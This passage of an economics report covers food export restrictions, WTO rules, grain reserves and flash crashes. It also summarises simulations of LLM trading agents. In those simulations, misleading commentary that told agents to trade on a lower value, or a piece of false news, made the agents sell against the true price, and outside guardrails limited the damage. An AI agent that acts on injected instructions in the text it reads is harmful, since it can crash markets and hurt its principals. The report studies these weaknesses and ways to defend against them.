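When c is 2, that happens once P exceeds about 3.3%. Better information can stop a restriction if governments have overestimated P. Trade rules can raise c, and reserves can lower P itself.

The game changes if governments mind large price rises disproportionately, as in Giordani and colleagues' model of loss aversion. Suppose c is 7 and every point of price rise above 12 counts double. If B holds back, A loses 11 by restricting and 10 by holding back, so it holds back. If B restricts, A loses 20 by holding back and 17 by restricting, so it restricts too. *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, from the sustainable development think tank IISD, likewise says that after one large exporter restricts, or one large importer rushes to buy, "it is perfectly rational for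 others to follow suit". In this version of the game, restraint can last without penalties if each government trusts the others to hold back. Giordani and colleagues' finding that restrictions make further restrictions more likely fits this version better than the prisoner's dilemma, in which governments restrict regardless of what the others do.

### The cost to importers

When many governments try to keep domestic food prices constant while world prices rise, income moves from importing countries to exporting countries. Antoine Bouët and David Laborde analyse this in *Economics of Export Taxation in a Context of Food Crisis* (2010). In their analysis, a large exporting country gains by raising its export tax, a large importing country loses by cutting its tariff, and small importing countries lose from both policies.

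Bouët and Laborde simulated the price surge of 2006–08 in a computable general equilibrium model, which calculates the prices that balance supply and demand across the world economy. In the model, export taxes and tariff cuts reinforce each other.

An importing country that cuts its tariff to offset rising world prices can soon reach zero. If a country buys wheat at $200 a tonne and charges a 20% tariff, its millers pay $240. If the world price then rises to $240, the government can keep the domestic price steady by abolishing the tariff, which loses it $40 a tonne in revenue. If exporters respond with taxes that push the world price to $280, the government has to subsidise every tonne by $40 to hold the domestic price at $240. The government is then $80 a tonne worse off than at the start, and consumers face the same domestic price as before.

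IISD cites another simulation in which a temporary 30% tax on wheat and maize exports after extreme weather raises prices by a further 17 percentage points. *The Threat of Export Restrictions on Food Security* (Staub, 2021) cites a May 2020 estimate by Espitia, Rocha and Ruta that uncooperative trade policy could triple the pandemic's initial effect on food prices. Tripling corresponds to a g of about 0.67, but governments stopped well short of that scenario.

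### Shared market data

The G20 launched the Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) in 2011, after the price rises of 2007–08 and 2010. FAO, which now hosts AMIS, says the idea came out of an emergency meeting it called on grains and rice, to which more than 100 countries sent representatives. The system covers wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, and its 28 members account for 80–90% of world production, consumption and trade in these crops.

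AMIS publishes a monthly report on harvests, stocks, prices and trade policy. It also has a Rapid Response Forum, where officials from member governments meet when markets become tense. The data should keep governments from mistaking a panic for a shortage, and the forum should give them some idea of what other members plan to do.

The OECD's *The role of transparency in avoiding a COVID‑19 induced food crisis* argues that timely, trusted information about rice stocks and production could have prevented the hoarding and export restrictions of 2007–08. This is plausible for Vietnam, whose officials extended the export ban before they knew how good the southern crop was. But the Philippine government overpaid for rice despite forecasts of a record harvest, and India restricted exports because of wheat prices and elections. Better rice statistics would not have changed either government's motives.

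The statistics remain uncertain. AMIS's *Market Monitor* (2026) publishes forecasts from three organisations side by side. In February, FAO expected world wheat stocks of 337 million tonnes at the end of the 2025/26 season, the International Grains Council expected 283 million and the US Department of Agriculture 278 million. The highest and lowest forecasts differ by 59 million tonnes, more than a quarter of annual world wheat trade. Differences in method may explain much of the gap, but a minister worried about supply can still rely on the lowest figure.

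The forum's record is mixed at best. It held an extraordinary meeting on 5 March 2022, nine days after Russia invaded Ukraine. Food Security Portal's *Extraordinary Meeting of the AMIS Rapid Response Forum* lists Russia, Ukraine and Indonesia among the countries represented, but not India or China. Indonesia banned palm oil exports less than eight weeks later, and India banned wheat exports two weeks after that. AMIS does not cover palm oil, and the forum cannot stop a member from restricting exports. Some governments may have decided against restrictions because of what they heard at the forum, but a database of restrictions would not record those decisions.

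### What WTO rules allow

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the core treaty of the WTO, forbids export bans and quotas but generally permits export taxes, although a high enough tax can hold back as much grain as a quota. The treaty also exempts bans "temporarily applied to prevent or relieve critical shortages of foodstuffs", but it does not specify how severe a shortage must be to count as critical or how long a temporary ban may last.

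Article 12 of the WTO's Agreement on Agriculture also requires a government that uses this exception to give "due consideration" to importers' food security, notify the WTO's Committee on Agriculture in advance and consult affected members on request. Developing countries are exempt unless they are net exporters of the product, and the article sets no penalty for ignoring these duties. In the game, the rules add very little to c.

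Compliance with the notification rules was poor during the pandemic. By February 2021 only six countries had notified the committee of food export restrictions, while Staub, using several unofficial sources, counted 32 that had imposed them. Not all of the other 26 broke the rules, since some were exempt and export taxes do not have to be notified. Even so, a government that relied on official notices would have missed most of the restrictions. The committee also has trouble getting answers to ordinary questions. WTO's *Members review trade trends for farm products, agricultural policies, discuss food security* (2026) reports a complaint in November that almost a third of the questions from the previous meeting had gone unanswered.

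WTO members agreed on one firmer limit in June 2022, when they promised not to restrict exports of food that the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, buys for humanitarian purposes. G20 leaders had made the same promise in 2011, but ten years later some of their governments were still blocking it at the WTO, according to Food Security Portal. The trade journalist Ravi Kanth reported that the 2022 decision contains a caveat that still allows countries to take their own measures. The decision does not cover commercial buyers, who set the market price.

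The same conference adopted a declaration that emergency measures should be "temporary, targeted, and transparent". The declaration is not legally binding, and India began restricting rice exports three months later.

Smaller groups have gone further. New Zealand and Singapore agreed not to restrict exports of 124 essential goods to each other, and 22 WTO members promised in early 2020 not to restrict farm exports. These pledges probably have little effect, because a government that expects to need export restrictions is unlikely to sign. IISD proposes that large exporters at least exempt purchases by the least developed countries from their restrictions. This would keep grain available to those countries, though many of their people might still be unable to afford it.

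### Public and regional reserves

The feedback formula gives a rough estimate of the grain that reserves would have to release. To reduce the price rise from 10% to 3.3%, the level at which restricting exports is no longer worthwhile, reserves would have to fill two thirds of the 2% shortfall, or 1.3% of world supply. For rice, with world use of about 555 million tonnes, that is 7.4 million tonnes.

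The ASEAN Plus Three Emergency Rice Reserve, which Southeast Asian governments agreed in 2011 to create with China, Japan and South Korea, is about a tenth of that size. Its members have earmarked 787,000 tonnes: 300,000 from China, 250,000 from Japan, 150,000 from South Korea and 87,000 from the Southeast Asian countries together. Releasing all of it at once would lower the price rise in the example by only about 0.7 points. Most of the rice stays in each government's own warehouses, so delivery in a crisis depends on governments that may themselves be considering export restrictions.

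The reserve could still matter if it kept one desperate buyer out of the market. The Philippine auction of April 2008 was for 500,000 tonnes, less than the whole reserve. Japan promised 300,000 tonnes and the price fell around the same time, though the promise went largely unkept. But the reserve has mainly supplied aid after disasters, so its record provides little evidence of whether it could stop a cascade.

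National reserves are much larger, and governments used them in 2020. Indonesia had distributed about 596,000 tonnes of state rice by mid-May, compared with 226,000 tonnes in the same period of 2019. India handed out six months of subsidised grain at once to prevent panic buying. Russia announced that it would sell 1 million tonnes from a state stockpile of 1.8 million, but it also imposed an export quota. Ukraine sold state flour and set a quota on wheat exports, though the quota hardly reduced them. Reserves did not always replace restrictions, although the quotas might have been tighter without the reserves.

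Reserves can also make a cascade worse if governments fill them after prices rise, because that buying raises g. The wish to rebuild stocks was one reason for India's long ban on wheat exports.

Cost is the other difficulty. FAO's *State of Agricultural Commodity Markets explores how best to cope with shocks*, published in July 2026, says that holding large stocks to stabilise domestic prices is very costly and fiscally unsustainable. It favours small emergency reserves that supply food to people in need. AMIS's *Market Monitor* (2025) similarly recommends reserves for short-term crises, not for long-term price control. Small reserves would have little effect on the world price, but they might reduce the pressure on a government to restrict exports, because the poorest households would suffer less from the same price rise.

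### Better information or larger stocks in 2020

Export restrictions affected 8% of the calories traded worldwide during the pandemic, compared with 16% in 2007–08, according to FAO. OECD attributes much of the difference to transparency, which it argues kept more governments from restricting exports and pressed the others to lift their restrictions quickly. Maximo Torero of FAO has also credited AMIS with helping to prevent price rises. Both organisations help to run AMIS, and neither compares 2020 with what would have happened without it.

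The OECD's own account offers a simpler explanation. Production and stocks of wheat, maize and rice were at or near record levels and energy was cheap, so governments had less reason to restrict exports, whether or not anyone published the figures.

Other episodes also suggest that AMIS doesn't deserve most of the credit. Export restrictions stayed limited in 2010–11, before AMIS was running, but were widespread and long-lasting in 2022, when it had been running for a decade. Stocks were also large in 2022, so they were not enough on their own to prevent a wave of restrictions once a war had physically cut off exports.

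There is some evidence that AMIS helps, though. OECD's *Export restrictions on staple crops since 2007* finds that countries used restrictions significantly more in 2007–08 than in either of the two crises since AMIS began. But larger stocks in the later crises could also explain this difference. A better test would compare crops that AMIS covers with crops it doesn't, when their stocks were equally large.

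The two explanations also depend on each other. Accurate reports can calm governments only when stocks are large. In 2007, an accurate report would have shown how far rice stocks had fallen and might have alarmed importers further. The large stocks in 2020 were probably the main reason for the milder outcome, and AMIS probably helped by making them visible.

### The case against binding limits

Farm trade negotiations at the WTO began in 2000. The ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 was the third in a row to end without a result on agriculture, according to Trade β Blog's *UPDATES* (2025), a running timeline of the talks. Export restrictions were on the agenda again on 23 November. One group of governments wanted clearer and stronger rules, according to the WTO's *Members briefed on food export restrictions history, safeguard mechanism* (2026). Another group wanted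 to preserve "policy space" for developing countries, and preferred to see the existing rules, which it considered broadly balanced, properly applied.

These governments have a serious case for bans, which work within days and require no budget, whereas a poor country may be unable to pay for cash transfers to millions of households. A binding limit on export restrictions would also constrain exporting countries without stopping richer importers from outbidding those countries' citizens for food. Nandi reported in *India seeks a carve out to export foodgrains to poor countries* that India asked in 2022 for more freedom to sell grain from public stocks directly to other governments. That would let an exporter help selected countries while keeping its market closed to the rest.

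Many developing countries also see a double standard. WTO rules limit farm support, and they count purchases for public stocks at government-set prices as part of it. About 80 developing members have asked to change how this support is calculated. If the rules make it harder to build reserves, governments have more reason to keep export bans available. Exporting countries reply that high official prices encourage overproduction, and at least one refuses to settle the matter outside a broader deal.

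The weakness in the case for policy space is that export restrictions harm importing countries, many of which are also poor. The case is also strongest for a country acting alone, since export bans in the game protect nobody once both governments impose them.

Exporters could give up restrictions in exchange for importers cutting their tariffs. But many developing countries want the right to raise tariffs when import prices fall, through the safeguard duty that Martin and Anderson analysed. Members could not agree in November whether to link that demand to export restrictions, and each side wants the other to stop insulating its market first.

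### What the remedies require

These remedies would depend on the same conditions whether an AI agent or a minister made the decisions. Shared data helps only decision makers who believe it and expect others to believe it too. An importer that trusts FAO's estimate of wheat stocks may still buy early if it expects its neighbours to panic. An AI agent could read every AMIS report within seconds of publication, but it would find the same three estimates, which differ by up to 59 million tonnes.

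Even with accurate data, governments need to commit to not restricting exports. In the prisoner's dilemma, both governments know the size of the shortage and restrict exports anyway. An agent instructed to protect one country's consumers would do the same. Its principal could forbid it to restrict exports, but could also lift that limit as soon as prices rose, much as governments now use the exception for critical shortages.

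A reserve requires less trust, because a government can open its own warehouses whatever other governments do. But faster decisions don't help if the warehouses are empty, so someone has to buy grain while it is cheap and pay to store it for years. They must also be willing to run the stock down when a worse harvest might follow.

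## Automated traders in futures markets and simulated markets

Simple trading programs amplified shocks long before LLMs began trading. In the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010, the price of futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, fell more than 5% in under five minutes and recovered almost completely within half an hour. The exchange recorded every trade. The programs behind the crash could not interpret news, but each followed a rule that served its owner's interests, much as a government does when it bans exports.

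### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Investors were already worried about Greece's debts. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, waiting orders to buy the E-mini, the main S&P 500 futures contract, had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it owned.

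The company used a program that aimed to make up 9% of the market's trading volume, measured over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The sale took 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, using human traders and programs that factored in price and time.

Selling in proportion to volume makes sense if heavy trading means there are many buyers. Suppose a program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. If 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, it sells 4,500 in the next. If other traders then pass the same contracts back and forth and volume doubles, the program sells 9,000, even though no more people want to hold the contracts.

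In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used the exchange's records to sort more than 15,000 accounts by their behaviour around the crash of 6 May 2010. Sixteen belonged to high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell constantly but hold little at any moment. These traders accounted for about a third of all trading in the three days before the crash, yet together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, even on 6 May. Between 2:32 and 2:45 that afternoon, investors making lasting changes to their holdings sold 30,000 more contracts than they bought. Most of the excess went to traders who sold shares as they bought the futures, and their selling spread the fall to the stock market.

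The fast traders had bought about 3,300 contracts by 2:41. They then sold some 2,000 of them, and the price fell 3% in four minutes. With few other buyers left, they traded mostly with each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price dropped another 1.7%. This trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

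Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders reacted to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three days before. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the study, concluded that these traders did not start the crash but made it worse. A rule can therefore be harmless on ordinary days and still amplify a shock too large for its users to absorb. In Giordani and colleagues' model, by contrast, governments become dangerous because they change their behaviour once prices pass a threshold. A test in calm conditions would miss the problem in both cases.

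Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some traders did not believe one fund had caused the crash. The timing gives their doubt some support. The fund had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes while the price was rising. Its selling alone can't explain the fall, because it sold even faster during the recovery, when buyers had returned.

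### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The safeguard halts trading if executing the waiting stop orders (instructions to buy or sell once the price reaches a set level) would move the price beyond a fixed range. During the halt, traders can still enter, change or cancel orders. Trading then restarts with an auction, as at the start of the day.

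When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its earlier level. The timing suggests that the pause helped by letting new buyers enter orders before the next sale. But this is a single event, and the low price might have attracted buyers even without the pause.

Individual shares fared worse than the futures. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, notes that Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture kept falling after the futures had started to recover. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy shares had programs that stopped automatically after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. Each firm withdrew separately, and there were then almost no buyers for small investors' stop orders. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The stock exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least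 60% away from those a few minutes earlier.

Orders accumulate when the whole market pauses, but traders who withdraw separately take their orders out of the market. The same distinction matters for food exporters. If every exporter stopped selling for a week to check its harvest, importers would face a shortage even if all the harvests were good.

### Cocoa in March 2011

A similar crash hit cocoa on 1 March 2011, while a ban on exports from Ivory Coast, the largest producer, was raising the price. The country was close to civil war. Alassane Ouattara, whom other countries recognised as the winner of its presidential election, had called for the ban to deprive his rival of tax revenue, according to ETF Trends.

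New York cocoa futures reached a 32-year high that day and then fell more than $450 a tonne in 60 seconds, a drop of about 13%. They regained $349 in the next minute. Reuters' *cocoa prices today* (2011) attributes the fall to a flurry of stop orders to sell. *In tense times, cocoa goes cuckoo* (2011) reported that the exchange, ICE, cancelled trades below $3,400 and that the price closed at $3,620, only $75 lower than the day before. *Markets tumble late as cocoa hits new 32-yr top* (Pastor and Brough, 2011) reported that cocoa set another 32-year high three days later.

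The cause is less certain than in 2010. *Cocoa trades waived off after algo inspired spike* (2011) describes the trading as "suspected computer-generated dealings", but traders at the time had no firm explanation. *Cocoa traders demand circuit breakers* (2011) reports that they asked ICE for circuit breakers, which interrupt trading after a sudden price move. ICE introduced them for cocoa, coffee, sugar, cotton and orange juice in April 2012 (ICE, 2012).

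Crashes like this have not clearly become more common as automation has grown. CFTC staff (2018) examined 2.2 billion trades in 16 futures contracts from 2012 to 2017 and found no consistent increase in the frequency or size of sharp price moves. Over nearly the same period, the share of automated orders rose in every futures market, according to National Law Review's summary of the agency's later study. These findings are somewhat reassuring about automation in general, but the data end before anyone traded with LLM agents.

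### Minutes in futures markets, months in food markets

The cocoa crash was over in two minutes, whereas the export ban kept supporting the price. The crash did not reduce anyone's cocoa stocks, so anyone who thought the price too low could correct it by buying immediately. In a food crisis, grain is missing or held back, and a high price brings more to market only as owners open their warehouses or farmers bring in the next harvest. In the 2007–2008 crisis, the price of rice peaked about seven months after India's first export ban.

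An exchange can also stop all its traders at once and cancel the worst trades. No organisation has that power over governments. The nearest equivalent is the WTO rule that a government should give notice before it bans food exports, and few governments gave notice during the pandemic.

Brief spikes in futures prices could still affect import decisions, which are usually made much more slowly. A minister who takes a week to decide on an import order will hardly notice a price spike that lasts two minutes. An AI agent that checks futures prices every minute might place the order during the spike, and the purchase would stand after the price had returned to normal. No such case is on record, but the risk follows from giving an agent both fast data and the authority to buy.

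### Why a thousand agents can share one error

The trading programs of 2010 followed different rules that happened to work badly together. LLM agents could create a different risk, because many traders may rely on a few models trained on similar text. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this reliance on similar models matters.

They divide each agent's order into two parts:

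order = λ × (true value − price) + r

The first part pushes the price towards its true value, and λ measures how strongly. The second part, r, is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or to gloomy commentary. We call r the agent's error, although the reaction may sometimes be sensible. The price moves with the average order, so the errors' effect on the price depends on their average.

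Suppose N agents each have an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if it is 1, they are always the same. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the sum by N to get an average divides its variance by N²:

variance of the average error = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²]/N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

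The term (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks as agents join. The term ρσ² does not contain N, so adding agents never removes it.

If each agent's typical error is 10 percentage points, σ² is 100. With a ρ of 0.5 and 10 agents, the variance of the average error is 50/10 + 50 = 55, so the average is typically off by 7.4 points. With 1,000 agents, the variance is 50/1,000 + 50 = 50.05, and the average is typically off by 7.1 points. Adding 990 agents reduces the error by only 0.3 points.

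| Correlation ρ | Typical average error, 10 agents | Typical average error, 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 points | 0.3 points |
| 0.1 | 4.4 points | 3.2 points |
| 0.5 | 7.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 1 | 10 points | 10 points |

Even with a weak correlation of ρ = 0.1, a thousand agents do no better than ten independent ones. No number of agents can do better than 1/ρ independent ones, which is two when ρ is 0.5. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a study of a prediction market in which ten LLM forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. By the formula, that corresponds to a ρ of about 0.7.

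Using models from several companies removes only some of the correlation. Ross and colleagues separate r into a part shared by agents from the same model family, a part shared by all agents because of their common circumstances, and noise specific to each agent. Mixing families removes the first source of correlation between agents from different families, but not the second. In their simulated market, the main shared circumstance was that traders started with the same cash and holdings, so they ran out of one or the other at about the same time. Importers whose grain reserves run low in the same month are in a similar position.

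### Correlation between seven models

To measure ρ, Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in the gap between price and true value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario. They then removed the part of each model's orders that the gap explained and calculated how closely the rest matched for each of the 21 pairs of models.

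A single model's remaining variance was 0.021, of which averaging across models could not remove 0.010. That implies a ρ of roughly 0.5. The average of ten such agents would have a variance of about 0.011, and the average of a thousand would have a variance of 0.010.

Pairs of more capable models were more alike. Capability explained about half of the variation in similarity between pairs, with an R² of 0.475 using scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which answer they prefer, and 0.58 using MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more providers would not solve the main problem.

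The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The study's appendix lists eight models, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but the 21 pairs compared include only seven of them. Whichever model was left out, only three pairs are from the same company, too few to rule out a company effect. The pairs are also not independent observations, since each model appears in six of them, so the link with capability is less certain than the reported significance suggests.

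The range of models also matters, since it runs from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small Meta model, to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. A weak model that answers partly at random won't closely match any other model, which by itself would produce a link between capability and correlation. The link might be much weaker among strong models. Averaging five answers also removes some of the variation between runs of one model, so single orders would match less closely than these averages do.

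A matching r does not necessarily mean that the models share a mistake. If two models buy because analysts are optimistic, their orders match, but the analysts may be right. Ross and colleagues suggest that capable models pick out the same features of a situation, or that training them to give answers people like makes them similar, but they did not test either explanation.

### LLM traders in a simulated market

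Ross and colleagues next built a market for a single asset, in which LLM agents trade alongside *noise traders*, simple programs that buy and sell at random. The asset's true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 in round 33 of 100 and drops to 90 in round 66. Each agent sees the current and recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and an imprecise estimate of the true value. In each round, the price changes by

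δ × (purchases − sales)/N

where a larger δ means that the same orders move the price more.

Each simulation used copies of one model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite), and Ross and colleagues ran every setting five times with different random seeds. The more noise traders they replaced with LLM agents, the closer the price stayed to the true value. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, corrected prices least well, with an average gap of 2.10 in markets with only LLM agents, compared with 1.69 for Haiku and 1.33 for Gemini. The models that traded more strongly against a mispricing had smaller gaps (λ was 1.15 for Sonnet, 1.25 for Haiku and 1.51 for Gemini).

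This shows that correlated behaviour can dampen a shock when agents agree on something true. But the agents had an estimate of the right price, while the noise traders traded at random. Almost any program that bought below the estimate and sold above it would have done better than they did.

In each round of a further experiment, all the agents read the same eight pieces of market commentary. When the comments were mixed and generic, the LLM agents still kept the price close to the true value. In the other version, all eight comments claimed that the estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. The average gap between the price and the true value then grew as LLM agents replaced noise traders, and it reached five to seven times the baseline when all the traders were LLM agents. Ross and colleagues ran each setting three times, with Haiku 4.5,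 Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

When the true value jumps to 120 and the price is still 100, an agent should buy. If misleading comments convince it that 120 is 25–30% too high, it puts the value at 92 to 96 and sells instead. With mixed commentary, every order moved the price in the right direction. Misleading commentary reduced that share to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and a worse-than-chance 42% for Sonnet.

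The setting was extreme because the comments were unanimous, appeared in every round and included an instruction, and agents had no other source to check. The market simulations also varied the share of LLM agents rather than their total number, so they do not test the claim that the shared error would persist in a larger population. Ross and colleagues checked that claim only by averaging the recorded answers of two to eight models, and they say larger populations still need testing.

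One half of the result applies to food trade better than the other. An LLM trader in this market makes money by buying when the asset is cheap, which also brings the price back to its true value. But a government that bans exports to protect its consumers pushes the world price further from where it would otherwise be, and accurate shared information would not make the ban stabilising. A shared misreading could still spread among governments much as it did among these traders. If AI agents all believed a false report of an export ban, like the one about Brazilian rice in 2008, they would all react to it.

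### The number of agents and the depth of a fall

Most tests of LLM trading agents measure how well one system trades. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 such systems and found that only 47 of the studies accounted for transaction costs. Tests on historical prices also cannot show how hundreds of agents would move a market together, because past prices do not react to new orders.

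Wang and Saxena simulated that case. They first gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash 108 descriptions of a market, three times each, and recorded the orders. In each description the agent owned 300 shares. Without news, Luna never traded. DeepSeek often sold after a steep fall if it was already losing money, and did so in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% in five minutes. Gemini sometimes bought after a fall and sometimes sold. When the description included a piece of false bad news, Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold in all of them, and they nearly always sold everything.

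In the simulated market, one stock with a true value of $100 trades for an hour. Each agent decides once every four minutes, at staggered times, and copies the recorded behaviour of its model. Other traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. A sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes is about 733 shares a second, so the price should fall by about 733/80, or $9.17, before these buyers absorb the sales. Without LLM agents, the simulated fall is 9.2%, about as deep as the crash of 2010.

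The table shows how DeepSeek agents change this fall. The figures are the deepest point of the fall, averaged over 50 runs. The last column gives the feedback gain that would produce the same result, taking the 9.2% as the first fall.

| DeepSeek agents | Deepest fall | Corresponding g |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 0 |
| 200 | 13.8% | 0.33 |
| 400 | 17.3% | 0.47 |
| 800 | 23.7% | 0.61 |

With 400 agents, g is close to the 0.45 that Martin and Anderson's estimate implies for rice between 2005 and 2008. The match is a coincidence, because g here depends on how many agents Wang and Saxena put into a market of a given size. The table shows that the same decision rule amplifies a shock more when more agents follow it, much as a larger w, the share of the market that insulates, increases g in the feedback formula.

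The choice of model matters as much as the number of agents. The fall is 11.6% with 800 Gemini agents and stays at 9.2% with any number of Luna agents. An equal mix of the three models gives 12.8% with 400 agents, about the same as the 12.4% average of their separate results. Mixing therefore helps in this case mainly because it replaces some DeepSeek agents with others that react less to falling prices.

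The price falls further when the agents decide more often, because they sell again before other traders have absorbed the earlier sales. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price falls 24.6% when they decide every two minutes instead of every four, and 35.9% when they decide every minute. When the interval varies from agent to agent, between one and ten minutes, the price falls 13.3%.

False news causes a crash differently, because the agents react to the news rather than to the price. In a market without LLM agents, false news lowers the price by only 0.1%. With 100 DeepSeek agents, the price falls by at least 5% in 2% of runs, and with 200 it does so in 92%. With 300 agents of any of the three models, it does so in every run. The 300 agents own 90,000 shares in total. Another seller in the simulation sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, and the price falls by only 2.6%. The agents cause a larger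 fall with fewer shares because they all sell within four minutes.

These results rest on nine recorded answers for each market situation. When Wang and Saxena redrew those answers at random, the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents mostly stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%, so small samples do not explain the fall. They also let Luna make live decisions after the false news instead of copying its earlier answers, and the market crashed as often as before. The number of agents needed for a crash depends on the size of the market. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough for a crash in every run. The US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026, though these accounts do not all hold the same share or use the same model.

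### Limits on trading agents

A *guardrail* is a fixed limit on what an agent may do. Wang and Saxena tested several that work outside the model, so the LLM's answers cannot override them. The table shows the deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents. The moderate sale is 120,000 shares over ten minutes, and the large sale is the one described above.

| Limit | False news | Moderate sale | Large sale |
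|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Cap holdings and stop agents that have lost 3% | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Require a second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| *No LLM agents in the market* | *0.1%* | *2.6%* | *9.2%* |

A freeze on orders works against every shock. Requiring a second source prevents the crash after false news but does nothing when agents react to a real fall in price. This check can also fail if one news outlet copies another. When the check covered only half of the 400 agents, the market still crashed in 88% of runs.

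The effect of a loss limit depends on what it makes the agent do. In the table, an agent must stop trading once it has lost 3%. Wang and Saxena also tried the more familiar stop-loss order, which sells the agent's shares at the same 3% loss. With these orders, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because one agent's sale lowered the price enough to trigger the next agent's order, and so on.

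A grain importer could set up the same chain by telling its purchasing agent to refill the reserve whenever stocks fall below a fixed level. If many importers did so, each purchase would leave less for the others and trigger more buying. A cap on purchases would break the chain, but it is riskier for an importer than for a trader, because a country may run out of food if its agent stops buying, while an investor whose agent stops trading still owns the shares.

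The exchange pause in the simulation copies the one that applies to large US shares. It keeps the price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes and stops trading if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. It never started in 300 runs with false news and 200 or 400 agents, because the agents' sales were spread over four minutes and the average fell along with the price. After the large sale, it started about twice per run and reduced the price fall from 17.3% to 12.9%. The 2010 pause had a different trigger, the stop orders waiting in the market, so the two results do not conflict.

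Freezing orders also has a drawback, since normal trading can trigger a freeze. In an hour without a shock, 400 DeepSeek agents set off an average of 0.6 false freezes, and 400 Gemini agents, which trade more, set off 2.4. Raising the threshold reduces false freezes and still prevents nearly all of the damage.

Published designs mostly lack such guardrails. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for LLM trading systems and found none that could halt trading without waiting for the model to answer. Seven of the 15 came with code, and none of that code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. The law requires such controls for ordinary trading programs. The SEC requires brokers to block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their open orders at once.

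## AI agents running a supply chain in the beer game

An agent that buys physical goods waits weeks for delivery and has to order again before it sees the result, whereas a trading agent can reverse a bad order within minutes. The beer game, which MIT developed in the 1960s to teach management students, isolates this difficulty. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a single supply line. Each week, every player ships what its customer has ordered, as far as its stock allows, and then orders from the next company up the line, except the factory, which decides how much to brew. Beer arrives about four weeks after a player orders it, or later if the supplier has run out. Players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what consumers buy.

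Each player pays $0.50 a week for every case in stock and $1 a week for every case owed to a customer. The four players try to minimise their combined costs.

### How a small change in demand grows

The bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass from shop to factory, appears even in a simplified game where goods arrive immediately. Suppose each of the four companies wants to end the week with as much stock as its customer has just ordered. Each sells 4 cases a week and holds 4 in stock, and then customers start buying 5. The retailer needs 5 cases to sell and 5 to keep. It has 4, so it orders 6. The wholesaler then needs 6 to sell and 6 to keep, so it orders 8, and orders keep growing at each step up to the factory.

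| Week | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| *Bullwhip ratio* | *1* | *2.5* | *13.5* | *94* | *344* |

Customers bought one more case a week, and the factory brewed 20 cases and then nothing for two weeks. Each company mistook its customer's one-off restocking for a lasting rise in demand. The last row shows the variance of each company's orders over the five weeks divided by the variance of customer demand.

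### What people do in the game

With real delays, players also lose track of what they have already ordered. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed 11 games with students and executives. Customers bought 4 cases a week at first and 8 from the fifth week on. Factory orders reached an average peak of 32 cases, and teams' costs averaged ten times what a simple ordering rule would have achieved with the same information. The rule, which also describes most players' behaviour well, is

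order = expected demand + α × [(target stock − stock) + β × (target on order − cases on order)]

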